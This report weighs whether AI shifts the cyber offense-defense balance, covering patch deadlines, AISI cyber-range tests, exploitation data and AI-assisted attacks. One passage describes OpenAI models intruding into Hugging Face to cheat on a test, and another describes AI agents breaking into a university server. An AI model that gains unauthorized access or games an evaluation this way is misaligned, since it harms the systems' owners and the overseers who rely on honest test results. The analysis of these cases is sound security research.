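Averages also hide the organizations that are furthest behind. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely on legacy software, have too few security staff and install patches slowly. Neglecting security may once have been a reasonable gamble for a small firm with little to steal, because it was rarely worth a skilled attacker's time. Murphy and Stone argue that AI makes the gamble worse by lowering the cost of each attack. AI also shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attacks, so matching the patching speed of today's best defenders would not be enough.

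Industrial systems are among the hardest to update. A report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, includes a survey in which only 15% of industrial operators patched monthly or more often. Many power plants, water utilities and similar operators run customized equipment and struggle to test patches on it. The AI systems from DARPA's contest could help with the testing, because their developers had to build in ways to check patches. But operators have been slow to adopt them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations. Some organizations thought their own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission.

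The US government is trying to speed up installation by order, at least in its own agencies. On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a binding directive that sets a deadline for each flaw according to its risk. The reason given in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) is that attackers' use of AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. An agency has to answer four questions:

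1. Can people outside the agency reach the affected machine?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

When a flaw is the worst case on all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also look for signs of a break-in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The search matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. An agency can also change a deadline by reducing the risk in another way, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

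Three days is a small fraction of the 43-day median Verizon found. CISA argues that agencies can meet the deadline because so few flaws are that urgent. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Postponing the minor ones is supposed to free staff for the urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

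Agencies have already had some practice. On October 27, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days left to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. But the directive gave agencies 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to start meeting its deadlines, so it is too early to say whether they can do so routinely.

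CISA encourages everyone else to follow the same rules but cannot require them to. Some private companies will have to move faster anyway, because FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, is making its own matching rules mandatory from the same date. The directive does not bind private hospitals, factories or small businesses, which are likely to include many of the trailing-edge organizations.

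## Do attacks so far show that attackers are ahead?

An unpatched flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. AI can now break into a well-protected test network for under $200, yet recorded attacks have grown more slowly than the number of published flaws. Both can be true, because tests measure what AI can do under chosen conditions, while attack records include only the attacks that people have noticed. Neither shows who gains strategically, because that also depends on how defenders respond.

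### What AI can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

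Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. They received only that goal, so they had to devise their own methods and build or repair their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

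Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion, whereas a well-staffed company might notice one within 15 hours. AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. A real network could be easier to attack in other ways, because it has careless users and forgotten old machines, which Zero Energy lacked. AISI also thinks larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve the models' results.

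Disabling the safeguards matters less if attackers can get a similar model without them. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where its maker cannot enforce restrictions. In 2025, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cybersecurity tasks. AISI later found a narrower gap, but that comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

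The company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware as well as on simulations. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite."

None of these tests had an opponent. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which two AI teams attacked each other's machine while defending their own. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defense, and the results for the 46 teams were as follows:

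| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept all services running and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defenders appear well ahead if patching one flaw counts as success. When they also had to keep services running, their success rate was slightly lower than the attackers', but the difference was small and could be due to chance. Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that AI favors attackers.

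However, this is weak evidence that the two sides are equal. Under the strictest definition, 7 teams defended successfully and 13 attacked successfully, and so few matches could easily fail to reveal a real lead for attackers. The matches lasted only 15 minutes and used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Defenders had full control of their own machines, while attackers started with only an address. Two authors work for the company that makes the software they tested. The more useful finding is that 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw failed to keep every service running, though the patch did not always cause the failure.

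### What attackers have been seen doing

Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026:

| Measure | Earlier figure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws | About 450 (second half of 2025) | 495 |
| Share exploited by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

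The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of new CVEs rose 45%. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. Attackers were therefore not using new flaws as fast as researchers were publishing them. They may exploit more of these flaws later, since exploitation often begins months or years after publication.

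The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 suggests that attackers are getting faster, but it could have other causes. When researchers publish more flaws, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is new, so the typical exploited flaw is younger even if attackers work at the same speed. Security firms may also be noticing attacks sooner.

The lower share of flaws exploited by the day of publication is just as hard to interpret. The share could fall because attackers are using more old flaws, even if zero-day use has not dropped. Zero-day attacks are also missing from the data until defenders discover them, so the latest figures are the most likely to be too low.

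Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% overall ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs. But the overall ratio includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to exploit, so it does not measure the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. The rate for AI-found flaws is also uncertain because it is based on only 14 cases.

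The list combines Garrity's record of flaws reported through Project Glasswing with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A more basic limit is that attackers do not report their discoveries to either source. The 1.3% figure therefore indicates how often attackers use flaws that defenders found with AI, not how many flaws attackers are finding with AI themselves.

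Garrity concluded that AI's ability to find flaws had been "overhyped" and that, for now, better models were more likely to help defenders. VulnCheck sells a service that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from the message that only a few matter. Its data also depend on who is looking for attacks. Patchstack, which specializes in WordPress security, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws, and a third of the 495 affected WordPress and other systems for managing websites.

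Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, which reports figures from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates that exploitation of a flaw began an average of seven days before a patch was available. This seems to contradict VulnCheck's figure of 80 days, but the two are measured differently. VulnCheck counts from the publication of a flaw's CVE and reports a median, while Mandiant's figure is a mean, which a few extreme cases can change a great deal.

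A negative mean time from patch to exploitation does not show that patches usually come too late. Suppose attackers exploit two flaws 100 and 20 days before their patches, and three others 5, 30 and 50 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus five, and most of the flaws had a patch before anyone exploited them.

The two firms also studied different attacks. Mandiant's metrics come from its own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition*, while VulnCheck collects reports from many sources. Most of the change Mandiant found came before the latest AI models. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one by 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

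Newer data suggest that exploitation sped up in 2026. Greig (2026) reports in the news site The Record that 141 flaws were disclosed and exploited from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Monthly disclosures doubled over the same period, from 5,045 to 10,740. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation to quicker use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days." One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and published details than to search for new flaws. If so, much of their advantage comes from slow installation of patches, as CSET's simulation would predict.

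AI can also start this race by helping a defender find the flaw. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how researchers hurried in October to patch a flaw in PHP that AI had discovered. Details leaked online, and attempts to exploit the flaw surged.

### Attackers' own discoveries

In a few known cases, attackers have used AI to develop zero-day exploits. Google announced the earliest in May (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). The exploit let an intruder get past the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool. Zafran's *Google Confirms AI Built a Zero-Day for Mass Exploitation* (2026) adds that Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the operation before the attackers could use the exploit on a large scale.

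In September, attackers went further. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes an intrusion that Amazon investigated. A human operator chose the targets and the goal, and AI agents selected the methods. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that researchers use to label medical scans, and eventually took full control of a university's server. Amazon suspects that the same operator broke into a second university but has not confirmed it. Amazon linked the attack to China with moderate confidence but did not establish that a government was behind it.

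The target was easy to attack because MONAI Label does not require a login unless its owner turns that feature on. But the case also shows how slow repair can be. The maintainers added a fix to the source code on October 19, but by November 21 there was still no fixed version to install.

Amazon could reconstruct the attack because the operator had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. A more careful attacker would have been harder to discover, so the number of known cases is a minimum and can't be used to estimate how many others there are.

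In November, Google reported real attacks in which an AI framework had exploited flaws autonomously (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Patches for these flaws already existed (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), and installing them promptly would have closed the flaws.

### Who gains once defenders respond?

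Security companies disagree about who is ahead. Garrity thinks better models currently help defenders more, but researchers at Palo Alto Networks warn that attackers are already moving too fast for modern defenses (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI tipping the scales toward cyber adversaries*). Lohn's 2025 review for CSET helps explain how both views can seem reasonable. It lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considers how AI might change each one. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

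Some people argue that attackers need only one success, and others that attackers must get through every defense. Both can be true, because an attacker can choose among many targets but usually has to pass several barriers inside each one. Suppose a network has five barriers and each stops half the attempts that reach it. A single attempt has about a 3% chance of passing all five. If AI lowers the cost of attempts enough for an attacker to make 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%.

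This is one way to understand a warning Lohn gave in December 2025. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes it as a concern that layered defenses may break down against attackers who adapt and work on a large scale. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the arithmetic suggests.

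But Lohn also lists defenders' ability to observe their own networks. The 97 or so failed attempts in the example give them many chances to notice the attacker and respond. Layers therefore protect a network much better when someone is monitoring them, which nobody was doing in Zero Energy.

Defenders also need reliable tools. An attacker may lose little when an attack fails, but a defensive AI that shuts down a hospital's records system causes the kind of harm an attack would. In the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, for example, defenders did much worse when they had to keep services running. More reliable AI would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have more to lose from its mistakes.

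Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, makes a stronger case for defense in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. Maschmeyer argues that attackers need creativity and deception, which AI does poorly, while defenders need fast and accurate detection, which it does well. AI would then make attacks quicker and cheaper without making them much more likely to achieve their goals. Attackers would still have a brief advantage, because compliance procedures slow defenders' adoption of AI.

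Schneier expects a similar sequence, but his reason is that old code remains in use. Good detection could protect a machine that nobody can patch, so if Maschmeyer is right, the dangerous period could end before most old software is gone.

The claim about creativity already looks weak. The models in Zero Energy invented ways into a network with no planted route, and the agents in the MONAI Label attack found a flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about. The claim about deception is harder to judge, because Zero Energy had no defenders to deceive.

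Maschmeyer's main example is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out to cheat on a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of its own AI agents. Maschmeyer says the models were caught because they clumsily tried to find and exploit flaws on a large scale, taking 17,600 actions within four days, or about three a minute.

The case shows that AI can help a capable company catch a noisy intruder. Maschmeyer writes that detection came "almost instantly," but the models still got in, and the four days of activity suggest that detection did not stop them immediately. The models were also trying to cheat on a test, not to spy unnoticed for months. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could tell a model to work slowly. The attack would take longer, but at prices like those in Zero Energy it might still be cheap.

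Hugging Face is also not a typical victim, because it is an AI company that already had AI tools monitoring its network, while many small firms have nobody to investigate an alarm. Known cases also underrepresent failures of detection, because nobody can report an intrusion that went unnoticed. Attackers may soon be better, too. OpenAI said the intrusion did not involve Astra, which was still unreleased at the time.

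Maschmeyer's argument is most convincing for state operations that need access to a particular system and must stay secret. It is less convincing for criminals who can attack thousands of small companies and move on from any that notice. Maschmeyer accepts that small and medium-sized firms are likely to be the most attractive targets, and expects the largest organizations to benefit most from defensive AI because they have the most data to train it on.

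### Is there one balance?

Because of these differences, a single overall verdict may not mean much. Lohn divides attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders, and their targets into governments, critical infrastructure, large organizations and smaller ones. AI may do little for an insider who already has a password but a great deal for a thrill seeker who could not previously write an exploit. A bank can pay staff to watch its network around the clock, while a water utility may have old equipment and no one to monitor it.

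The answer also depends on what "advantage" means. Lohn notes that the offense-defense balance can refer to money, damage, the incentive to attack or even inconvenience. If a company doubles its security budget and suffers half as many break-ins, attackers have gained by one measure and lost by another. Lohn doubts that a single balance can or even should be defined, and thinks it more useful to ask how AI changes the existing balance. That question can have a clear answer for a particular kind of attacker and target even when the overall balance is unclear.
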